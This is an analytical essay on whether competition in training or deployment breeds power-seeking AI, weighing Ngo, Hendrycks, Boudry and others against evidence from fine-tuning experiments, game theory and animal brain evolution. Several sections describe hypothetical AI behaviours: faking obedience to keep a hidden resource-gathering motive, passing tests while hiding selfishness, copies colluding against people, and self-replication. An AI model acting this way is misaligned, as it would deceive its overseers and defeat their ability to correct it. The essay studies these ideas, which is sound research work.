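If hard tasks can also come from sources other than rivals, an engineer choosing between sources will want to know what else an agent learns from rivals. Ngo argues in *Multi-agent safety* that an agent may learn from them to want power, and that later training probably won't undo this. Dan Hendrycks (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, but he focuses on the competition that begins after training, when companies and armies choose which systems to use.

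### Ngo's argument about core motives

Ngo's argument has four premises:

1. In a world of competing agents, some motives pay off in almost every situation. Ngo expects gathering resources and building coalitions to be among them.
2. Long training reinforces these motives until they become "core motivations".
3. Training for a real job comes later and is short, so it is unlikely to remove them reliably.
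4. An agent with such a motive can do well in the later training by pretending, and pretending is easier to learn than giving the motive up.

Ngo's example is an agent that learned to amass resources in a simulated world because they were reliably useful there. Its developers then briefly train it to be a chief executive, and they don't want it to hoard resources for itself in that job. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could work out that the best way to get them in the long run is to act obediently until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo thinks the agent is more likely to pretend, because that takes "only one additional inference", while losing the desire means removing a goal that training has rewarded many times.

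The third premise rests on a comparison with people. People who spend a few years learning accountancy still get hungry and care about their children. According to one reply under Ngo's piece, the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. If the first mammals lived about 200 million years ago, the figure is 0.005%.

Developers could instead try to penalise bad motives during the long training, but Ngo doubts that "bad" has a clear meaning in a virtual environment, where an agent that takes another's berries harms nobody.

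The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a better-known argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and others have turned it into theorems. For example, an agent that wants to cure a disease has reason to get money and avoid being switched off. Ngo treats this as a separate point, because Bostrom starts with an agent that already has goals, whereas Ngo asks how training gives it goals. Once the disease was cured, Bostrom's agent would have no further use for the money, but an agent with the core motive Ngo describes would keep collecting it.

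### Which motives competition rewards

In 2021 Oliver Sourbut, who works in machine learning, gave a reason to take the first premise of Ngo's argument seriously. An agent trained on opposite tasks, such as building towers and taking them down, may learn to seek tools and teamwork whichever task it gets, because they help with both. Engineers may therefore be unable to cancel unwanted motives by training agents on opposite tasks.

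Sourbut also described competition without this pressure. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes fake pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves because the other does, but neither gathers anything or has to survive. The same is true of chess, where every game starts with the same pieces. The first premise is therefore plausible where agents compete for things they can keep and use later, but it doesn't follow from rivalry alone.

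### Does a useful habit become a goal?

Suppose two people keep full larders through ten years of food shortages. When the shops fill up again, one stops stocking up and the other carries on, having come to want a full larder for its own sake. During the shortage, nobody could have told them apart by their shelves. Similarly, training rewards an agent for gathering resources whether the agent treats them as a means or as an end, so it can't distinguish between the two motives.

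Sourbut distinguished reflexive motives, which produce a set response to a stimulus, from deliberative ones, which an agent uses to choose between plans. Ngo's chief executive needs a deliberative motive, because it has to compare taking a little now with taking more later. In evolution, simple attractions and aversions seem to have come before planning. An animal that could predict how a predator would pounce, but had no urge to run, would leave few descendants. If training follows the same order, an agent may have only a reflex for gathering when it starts to plan. The agent might then adopt gathering as a goal or keep the reflex as a separate habit. Sourbut thought both had happened in nature and left open which to expect in machines.

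*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that in some environments, an AI assistant that confuses a person's means with their ends produces very bad outcomes. In the paper's example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream and has to work out whether she values vegetables in themselves or as a means to something else. The assistant's mistake would be about Alice's goals, so the result doesn't show that agents turn their own useful habits into goals.

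The test for this disposition, as for any other, would be whether the agent still collects resources where they no longer help. In 2020, Ngo was not sure it was useful to describe even GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest language model, as having motivations.

### Does longer training make a motive permanent?

There is more evidence on permanence, because researchers can vary the amount and timing of training and measure what remains. Language models suit this work because developers pretrain them on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tune them, much more briefly, to behave as assistants.

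Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour when they get further training. The drift was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They also derived a rule from an idealised account of models as programs that compress text. When a little new data disturbs the model,

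loss of fit to the small dataset ≈ k × loss of fit to the large dataset,

where k is the size of the large dataset divided by that of the small one, and ≈ allows for a constant factor. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning text, the model loses its fine-tuning on the order of a thousand times faster. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two other studies, both from 2025, which found that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove later than the reverse.

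Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon almost never produced the other three. But if one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

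The time needed to suppress the old forms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, while the time needed to forget them was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppress them and quadruples the time to forget them. This supports Ngo's claim that brief training may change only what an agent does. It also suggests that long enough training can remove what underlies that behaviour, even if nobody intends it to. But these models retained knowledge rather than a motive, and an agent can keep knowledge after losing the motive to use it.

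Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Ngo's concern in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models on ordinary web text, in some cases adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving deception, power-seeking and the like. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without invented documents chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI. So a tendency from early training can survive later training.

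Two of their other results weaken the case that more training makes behavior more permanent. After fine-tuning, models trained on the good documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on less than a tenth as many of these documents, all in the last 1% of pretraining. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining started out worse than the ordinary model but behaved better after fine-tuning.

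*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can even make language models less stable during fine-tuning, so that small disturbances produce networks that differ more from one another. How much a tendency was reinforced therefore seems a poor guide to how long it will last. None of these models learned its tendencies by competing, and Tice and colleagues say that how language models form goals is understudied.

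### Is pretending easier than changing?

Sourbut imagined two employees who hear that their company would do better with a certain kind of product. One adopts the company's aim and the other wants a pay rise, but both spend the next few months trying to improve the product. A manager who rewards good products will reward them equally and give the second no reason to change. Similarly, if Ngo's chief executive pretends well enough, its training no longer penalizes the hidden motive. This is a better reason to worry than the number of inferences, because training does not select outcomes by counting steps of reasoning.

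But pretending is also difficult, because the agent has to recognise what its trainers want in every case and keep its long-term plan in mind without letting it affect its work. Ngo considers only two outcomes, and there is at least one more. The motive may stay tied to its original setting, as bluffing may stay tied to poker. A developer can't tell which outcome has occurred by watching the agent do its job well.

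### Selection after training

Hendrycks is concerned with a later stage, and the argument doesn't require agents to have competed in training. Companies and armies compete with each other, so they adopt the systems that work best and drop the rest. Hendrycks argues that this will amount to natural selection if three conditions hold, which are essentially Lewontin's:

- **Variation.** There will be many AI systems, and they will differ because their users have different needs.
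- **Retention.** New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever worked.
- **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of system will spread faster than others.

Hendrycks then predicts which traits will spread. A system can spread by being useful or just by seeming useful. Systems that are harder to switch off will last longer, and a system that gains influence can use it to secure its own adoption. Weak constraints also help, since an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law.

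Hendrycks calls these traits selfish but means only that they help a system spread, often at others' expense, as when a cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest. The system need not intend anything, so even replacing a human worker can be selfish in this sense. By that standard, a power loom was selfish when it put weavers out of work, and an old payroll program preserves itself, without wishing to, when people are afraid to switch it off.

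Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation to show that the logic doesn't depend on biology. When copies are exact, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how far systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all business agents have the weak rule about the law (z = 1) and half have the strict one (z = 0). If weak-rule agents leave three copies each and strict ones two, the covariance is 0.25 and w̄ is 2.5. The share with the weak rule rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, and after ten rounds it is about 98%.

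But if courts fine companies whose agents break the law, the strict agents may be the ones that leave three copies, and they take over just as quickly. The three conditions establish that something will spread, but not that it will be harmful. As evidence that safety loses out, Hendrycks cites developers' move from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that even their makers don't fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but an opaque system is not necessarily hostile.

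### Can a market change what a model wants?

Competitive training adjusts a model's internal settings directly, whereas customers choosing between competing products can only buy a product or not. Customers can therefore affect a model's motives only if those motives show in its behaviour and developers respond by changing how they train the next model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training of a single model to the development of an organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the evolution of a species.

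Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents doing arithmetic for 25 rounds. All used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

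In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer, so three in a row bankrupted them. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. At first they wrote about 309 tokens per answer, enough to bankrupt an agent in five rounds. The surviving instructions told agents to answer without showing any reasoning, and accuracy fell to 10%. Without selection, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance, so selection may not explain the whole rise in the first market.

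The second market supports Hendrycks on one point, because it made agents worse at their job even though nobody had penalised accuracy. But the market's rules determined the direction of change, and the model never changed. The agents didn't know the rules or get any feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming. The experiment shows that markets can select for bad behaviour, but it can't show whether they select for bad motives.

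In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that competition doesn't give AI hostile motives. A moth's disguise serves its genes, which spread if the disguise works, but a language model in use gains nothing when it deceives someone. This overlooks how customers influence training. If people prefer a model that flatters them, its makers have a reason to train the next one to flatter as well. That would still reward pleasing people rather than controlling them, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accordingly predicts that AI will become submissive and sycophantic. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that natural selection can favour AI behaviour that benefits people, but only under certain conditions.

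In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even selection under human control can go wrong, because people judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Ngo's chief executive would exploit this weakness. As long as it behaved as an honest rival would, selection by customers would neither favour nor remove its hidden motive.

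Both sides agree that the danger would be greater if AI systems copied themselves without human control, because traits that helped them do so would then spread directly. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent systems competing in this way could gravely endanger human societies. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though they don't attribute this to evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess each system, including the software around the model, for its capacity to evolve.

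## The view that motives follow what is rewarded

Competition can reinforce a hostile motive only if hostility is rewarded. Critics of Ngo and Hendrycks argue that hostility benefited our ancestors because of how they lived, and that a machine with a different history need not share their drives. Biologists and game theorists have also found that competition often rewards helping others, so an agent with rivals may learn to cooperate.

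### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun base this view on evolutionary history. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and leave more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but don't make it want to fight. The survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so in their view machine intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

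Zador and LeCun's best evidence is a comparison of male and female Asian elephants. Females live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Males gain much more by winning, although the sexes are presumably about equally intelligent. This supports the idea that motives follow rewards. But the comparison is less comforting than Zador and LeCun suggest, because it also shows that intelligent animals seek dominance when it is rewarded.

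LeCun later added, in a post that The Decoder reported, that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. That is true, but it is weak evidence about a system far smarter than everyone in the company.

Language models complicate the argument from history because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) accepts that models pick up patterns of ambition and self-preservation from human writing, but he argues that these patterns depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives. Tice and colleagues' experiment fits this view, since adding invented documents about AI changed how their models behaved.

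Drexler's main point is that a training step keeps whatever settings reduce the error on a task, whether or not they help the system survive. Even a program trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play it. Evolution differs because an animal that dies leaves no more offspring, so the animals in every surviving lineage have had to look after themselves.

Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, and his argument does not depend on evolution. Drexler replies that it applies only to systems that act on long-term goals, and that a system can reason about such goals without having any. Whether systems have such goals then depends on developers, who may well want agents that pursue long projects. Drexler lists economic pressure and long training by reward among the ways that self-preserving behaviour could still arise, but he worries more about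 systems that become so good at pleasing people that they weaken human judgement.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. In *The Selfish Machine*, they point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. Researchers have done something similar with foxes. Other breeders have selected for aggression to produce fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. A domesticated population can therefore still be dangerous, as AI systems would be if an army bred them to kill.

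They borrow from Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, traits pass from parents to offspring, each change is small and nobody plans it. AI developers copy their competitors, redesign whole systems at once and make changes because they expect them to work. For selection to produce selfish AI in the way it produced selfish animals, Boudry and Friederich think two conditions would have to hold over many generations:

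- **Reproductive autonomy.** The systems copy themselves, without people deciding which ones to copy.
- **Blind selection.** Whatever happens to survive and spread does so, and no intelligent agent chooses the winners with an aim in mind.

Escaping human control would meet only the first condition, because very intelligent systems might plan their own successors. People might still be harmed, but natural selection would not be the cause.

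A market doesn't meet the conditions either, since customers, companies and regulators choose what survives. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison works best for dangers that customers can see, such as plane crashes. A hidden motive may show no sign until it is too late to choose another supplier.

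Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They are less confident that breeders can stay in control. Farmers selected for traits that left their control intact, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. This could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026).

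Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But the example shows only that ability doesn't create a wish to escape, because a chess program's skill applies only to chess. Skill at writing software or persuading people is directly useful for escaping.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about models that anyone can download and modify. They think that so many people selecting for different things looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders making their own choices produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and that a similar diversity of aims makes it less likely that every line of AI will turn selfish. This is reassuring about the typical system, but a single selfish line could be enough to do harm.

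Boudry expects some AI systems to start reproducing without supervision one day, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. Attempts to remove them would then favour the copies that were hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". He doubts that unsupervised reproduction would end in catastrophe, because computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves. Evolution would also require inherited differences between the copies, but the study's findings make reproductive autonomy look less remote.

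### What a breeder can't see

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Volkswagen installed software that made its engines run more cleanly during US emissions tests than on the road. Hendrycks uses this case to argue that tests may reward only passing the test. He adds that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, partly because aggressive people can restrain themselves when they might get caught.

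Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so the argument is circular. They are right that hiding can't explain where the motive came from, but it can explain why the motive lasts, as with Ngo's chief executive.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that people will select AI systems by their outward traits, but says that breeders selected dogs the same way, knowing nothing about genes. A dog, however, doesn't know the standard it has to meet and can't choose to behave well only while it is being judged.

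### When helping a relative pays

Natural selection can favour an animal that helps another at its own expense. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition, now called Hamilton's rule:

rb > c.

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same gene for helping. It is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins.

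Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to bring food to a sister, who can then raise three more. Since ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, selection favours helping. If the recipient is a cousin, ⅛ × 3 is only 0.375, and selection works against helping. Selection would favour helping the cousin only if she could then raise more than eight extra chicks.

The benefit of sparing relatives can disappear if they compete mainly with each other, because one brother's success then comes at another's expense. Male fig wasps often fight, sometimes to the death, over females in the fig where they hatched. Stuart West and colleagues compared species in 2001 and found that males fought no less in species where the rivals were more closely related.

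Exact copies of a program have a relatedness, r, of 1, so selection among them would favour any help that benefits the recipient more than the helper loses. Between a program and a person, r is roughly zero, and no benefit to the person would make up for even a small loss to the program. Hendrycks therefore expects such selection to make AI systems favour one another over people. The prediction depends on whether the copies' success determines which programs spread. If a developer deletes every copy that colludes, collusion no longer helps the program to spread.

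### When two agents meet again

Unrelated agents can also do well by cooperating if they are likely to meet again. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores R = 3, and if both defect, each scores P = 1. If only one defects, the defector scores T = 5 and the other scores nothing. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does.

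Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates can expect R/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects at once gets T in the first round and P in every later one, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

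With a 90% chance of another round, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. With a 20% chance, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25. Above the threshold, cooperation can last, but it may not start. If each player expects the other to defect, neither has a reason to cooperate, however long they play.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such strategies in two computer tournaments, published in 1980. In the first, 14 programs submitted by specialists played one another, themselves and a program that moved at random, in games of 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit for tat won again, against 62 programs whose authors knew it had won the first tournament.

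Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any single game. It won overall by getting good results with many different opponents, which works only because the prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum. Axelrod then simulated selection by letting successful programs become more common. Some exploitative programs did well at first but declined once the programs they exploited became rare. Competition favoured cooperation even though kindness itself wasn't rewarded.

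Later work made tit for tat look less special. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving program would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second. Mistakes are a bigger problem for tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the pattern. Even if accidents are rare, their long-run average score falls from 3 to 2.25. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a version that sometimes overlooks a defection copes better with mistakes.

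In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a nastier strategy, in which an extortioner cooperates just often enough to make giving in worthwhile for its opponent. In one version, the extortioner's average score always exceeds the punishment score of 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. An opponent who tries to maximise its own score will cooperate every time, averaging 1.91 while the extortioner averages 3.73.

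Two extortioners who meet score only 1 point each, so extortion tends not to last in large populations. But Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found that it can do well when two separate populations evolve against each other, a situation closer to that of people and machines.

Programs can also cooperate against everyone else. In a 2004 rerun of Axelrod's tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some then gave up points to raise the scores of others, and the team took the top three places. Hendrycks fears similar behaviour from AI systems that favour their own kind. In experiments with signalling robots, relatedness also affected honesty.

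Reciprocity is weakest between strangers who will never meet again, because δ is then zero. Reputation can replace reciprocity if future partners hear about past behaviour, but not if an agent can change its name or stop the news from spreading. Hendrycks adds that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and that people may have as little to offer far more capable AI systems.

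The threshold makes his point precise. Suppose an agent is so powerful that it still gets 2.5 points a round after the other side stops cooperating. P is then 2.5 instead of 1, and δ must be at least 0.8. If P reaches 3, the agent loses nothing by ending the partnership, and cooperation would match defection only if the rounds were certain to continue forever.

### What each view predicts

Cooperation under threat may also be no more than a strategy, as bluffing is in poker, so it needs the same test in settings where it no longer pays. The views described so far lead to different expectations:

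- If intelligence needs rivals, learners without them should do worse on unfamiliar tasks, even with equally varied training and the same amount of computing. Among animals, species with more social competition should be cleverer than others that face equally hard problems in finding food.
- If hard and varied tasks are enough, that gap should close once the tasks are matched, and adding rivals should help only when it improves the tasks.
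- If competition breeds hostile motives, agents trained against rivals should hoard, deceive or attack more than equally capable agents trained alone. They should continue in new settings where it gains them nothing, and later training should struggle to stop them.
- If the drive to dominate comes from a particular history, making a system more capable should not by itself make it seek power. Where such behaviour appears, researchers should be able to trace it to the training text or the rewards.
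- If motives follow what is rewarded, changing the reward should change the behaviour even when the rivals stay. An agent without rivals should still learn to deceive if a persuadable judge rewards it for doing so.
- If relatedness and repeated meetings explain cooperation, agents should cooperate more with close relatives and with partners they expect to meet again, and less in a round that they know is the last.

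## Did competition make animals intelligent?

Biologists who study why some animals became more intelligent than others usually compare brain sizes, because no single intelligence test works for species as different as lemurs and squid. Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, but the evolution of large brains still needs explaining. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, so natural selection should shrink a brain that brings no benefit.

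### What large brains might be for

In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly pointed out that lemurs live in groups much like those of monkeys but are worse at learning about objects. She suggested that social life came first and shaped primate intelligence. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that apes seem cleverer than they need to be to find food, and that they use the extra intelligence to deal with each other. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, in which primates compete for food and mates within their groups and gain by outwitting each other. For example, a young baboon may scream as if an adult had attacked it, so that its mother chases the adult away from a root the youngster wants.

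Primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceive each other more often, according to *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017). But Dunbar and Shultz doubt that deception explains the large brains. If living in a group mainly meant being exploited by neighbours, animals would have little reason to stay. Antelopes and other hoofed animals gather on rich pasture, where they could exploit each other in the same way, yet they neither scheme nor have large brains. Dunbar and Shultz think scheming is more likely to be a consequence of living in large groups than the cause of large brains.

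Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is that primates need large brains to maintain lasting bonds and coordinate with their companions, partly for protection against predators. Group members still compete because they eat the same food, but the hypothesis treats this competition as a drawback of living together. A social explanation of intelligence can therefore emphasize competition, cooperation, or both.

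Ecological explanations attribute intelligence to the difficulty of getting food. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens at different times on different trees, and some foods have to be dug up or cracked open. Dunbar and Shultz object that most primate species rarely invent new ways of getting food, although brain size varies across all of them.

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that brains grew because they store useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or copies it from others. This could be knowledge of how to find water or how to deceive a neighbour. They argue that in the human line, each generation added to what it had learned from the last, which made a larger brain even more useful. This feedback can favour larger brains without an arms race.

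Other researchers emphasise cooperation, such as hunting together or sharing the care of young. The evidence that shared care favoured intelligence is mixed. Dunbar and Shultz note that marmosets and tamarins, whose fathers help to raise the young, have smaller brains than expected for their group sizes.

### Comparing species

Comparisons among primates give some support to the idea that both food and social life influenced brain size. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) studied 128 species and found that diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Leaf-eaters tended to have smaller brains. This may be because they need large guts, which use energy that could have gone to the brain, more than because leaves are easy to find.

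Group size had a slightly negative effect on brain size. The estimates imply that a species living in groups twice as large as another's for the whole 73 million years covered by the family tree would have a brain about 2.7% smaller. The effect seemed to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. But *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that larger groups went with larger brains in a sample of 83 primate species. In that analysis, the variety of foods a species eats predicted brain size more reliably than either measure of social life.

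Chambers and colleagues also compared 85 species of carnivores and found no support for the social brain hypothesis. Carnivores with larger home ranges tended to have a larger cerebellum, a region that helps with movement and possibly with spatial memory. Few bears or relatives of weasels live in groups, yet they have evolved larger brains much as dogs have. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* reports strong effects of both foraging and social life on birds' brain size, but the social effects are mostly not in the direction the classic social brain hypothesis predicts.

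Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are a more demanding test. They last shared an ancestor with us more than 500 million years ago. Many live alone, die after breeding once and never meet their parents, yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) collected data on 79 species after registering their predictions. They expected cephalopods to have larger brains in places with more food and more complicated surroundings.

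After allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, Basava and colleagues found that species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.07. Species that live in shoals had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller than the rest, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so there may be no difference. The result was similar when they left out the octopuses, which are mostly solitary.

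This is good evidence that an animal can evolve a large brain without living in a stable group. It is much weaker evidence about the role of rivals, because a solitary animal can have plenty of them. Researchers have recorded cannibalism in at least 21 of the 79 species. Fish hunt cephalopods and compete with them for prey, and squid and cuttlefish sometimes deceive each other when courting. A crab that hides from an octopus is also acting against it. Ecological explanations therefore include many contests, and social explanations include a lot of friendship as well as rivalry.

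The cephalopod data are also thin. The 79 species are about a tenth of those alive today, and for most of them only one brain was measured. Eleven species tolerate company without forming shoals, and these may have somewhat larger brains than solitary species. The cephalopod results also do not overturn the evidence from other animals. Basava and colleagues cite a recent review of many studies that found a positive relationship between social life and cognition overall, though most of those studies were of mammals and birds.

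### Why correlations don't settle the cause

Houses with pianos tend to have large living rooms. Some owners may have extended the room to fit a piano, but others bought a piano because they had the space, and rich people can afford both. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Comparisons of brain size also leave cause and effect unclear. Basava and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why cephalopods that live on the seafloor tend to have larger brains. Life on the seafloor may have favoured larger brains, larger brains may have helped cephalopods move to the seafloor, or the seafloor may have favoured some other trait that evolved together with brain size. Similarly, large brains may allow animals to live in large groups by helping them keep track of more companions.

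Trinidadian killifish are small fish that live in some streams with guppies, which compete with them, and in others without. Maggioni, Walsh and Dunlap (2026), in *Trinidadian Killifish (Anablepsoides hartii) From Streams With Parasitic Intestinal Nematodes*, found smaller brains and fewer new brain cells in killifish from streams with a parasitic worm. Infection is also more common where guppies live. Someone who compared only streams with and without guppies might therefore blame competition for an effect of the worms, or miss a benefit of competition that the worms had cancelled out.

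The evolution of human intelligence is harder to explain because it happened only once. Even if biologists knew why monkeys, crows and octopuses evolved larger brains, our ancestors might have evolved them for a different reason. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) suggests building mathematical models of possible causes and checking which ones match the fossil evidence and the way children grow.

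### A model in which food matters more than rivals

One such model is the "brain model", which Mauricio González-Forero and colleagues have developed since 2017. It follows a population of females, each with a brain, egg-producing follicles and the rest of a body. Energy links them in five steps:

1. A female spends energy on maintaining her tissues and on growing more of them. A kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much for maintenance as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue.
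2. Her genes determine how much of the energy for growth goes to each tissue at each age.
3. Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills, so a larger adult brain holds more skill.
4. Skill helps her get energy from her surroundings.
5. With more energy she can grow more mature follicles, which determine how many offspring she has.

The energy she uses at rest is

K × e × M^β,

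where M is her body mass, K and β are constants that come from measurements, and e is her efficiency at getting energy, between 0 and 1. An unskilled female has a low e and therefore less energy for growing any tissue, including her brain.

A female raises e by overcoming four kinds of challenge: looking for food alone, looking for food with a partner, trying to outsmart another female, and joining a partner to try to outsmart another pair. The researchers looked for the mixtures of these challenges that produced the adult brain and body sizes of each human species. For *Homo sapiens*, the best mixture was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% contests between groups, with no contests between individuals. For Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, it was 80% solitary and 20% cooperative, with no contests of either kind.

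Solitary challenges produced brains of this size only if further learning remained useful as skill increased. Someone who knows only how to gather nuts soon has little left to learn, but a community with fire, traps and medicines usually offers another useful skill to pick up. González-Forero therefore interprets this condition as a sign of accumulated culture, although the model doesn't represent culture directly.

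Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skill and save the energy a larger brain would need. Contests between individuals could start an arms race in which both competitors evolved larger brains, though neither may have gained an advantage. But as González-Forero (2024) explains in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, these contests didn't lead to stable brains and bodies of human size, because large brains needed too much energy.

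The model still includes scarcity. As the population grows, competition for resources lowers fertility until the population stops growing. Crowding can therefore reduce how many offspring a female has, even if no other individual outwits her. The model shows that crowding and a difficult environment can be enough for large brains to evolve without individuals competing to outwit each other, but it doesn't show that large brains can evolve when resources are plentiful.

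González-Forero also describes human brain size as a by-product. If a farmer keeps seed only from the wheat plants with the most grain, and the genes that increase grain also deepen the roots, the roots will get deeper even though the farmer doesn't select for deep roots. In the model, natural selection acts directly only on the number of mature follicles. Brains evolve to be larger because the genes that enlarge them also tend to produce more follicles later in life.

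This is less surprising than it sounds, because selection could not have acted directly on brains in the model, which assumes that every female has the same chance of surviving and that her fertility depends only on her follicles. The brain is still useful as a "by-product", since it helps to get the energy from which follicles grow.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on how early humans divided their time that could confirm the 60% figure. They chose the mixtures to match adult brain and body sizes, so the match is weak evidence. The model also produces a long childhood and a growth spurt before adolescence, which is more impressive, though the researchers adjusted some of its other settings by hand to fit human growth. Some of its other results are wrong. Neanderthal brains grow much too early, and brain size swings between about 400 grams and nearly a kilogram on the way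 to *Homo habilis*, an early human species. The model includes only females that reproduce without mating, so it can't test whether competition for mates increased intelligence.

### Models in which conflict does drive intelligence

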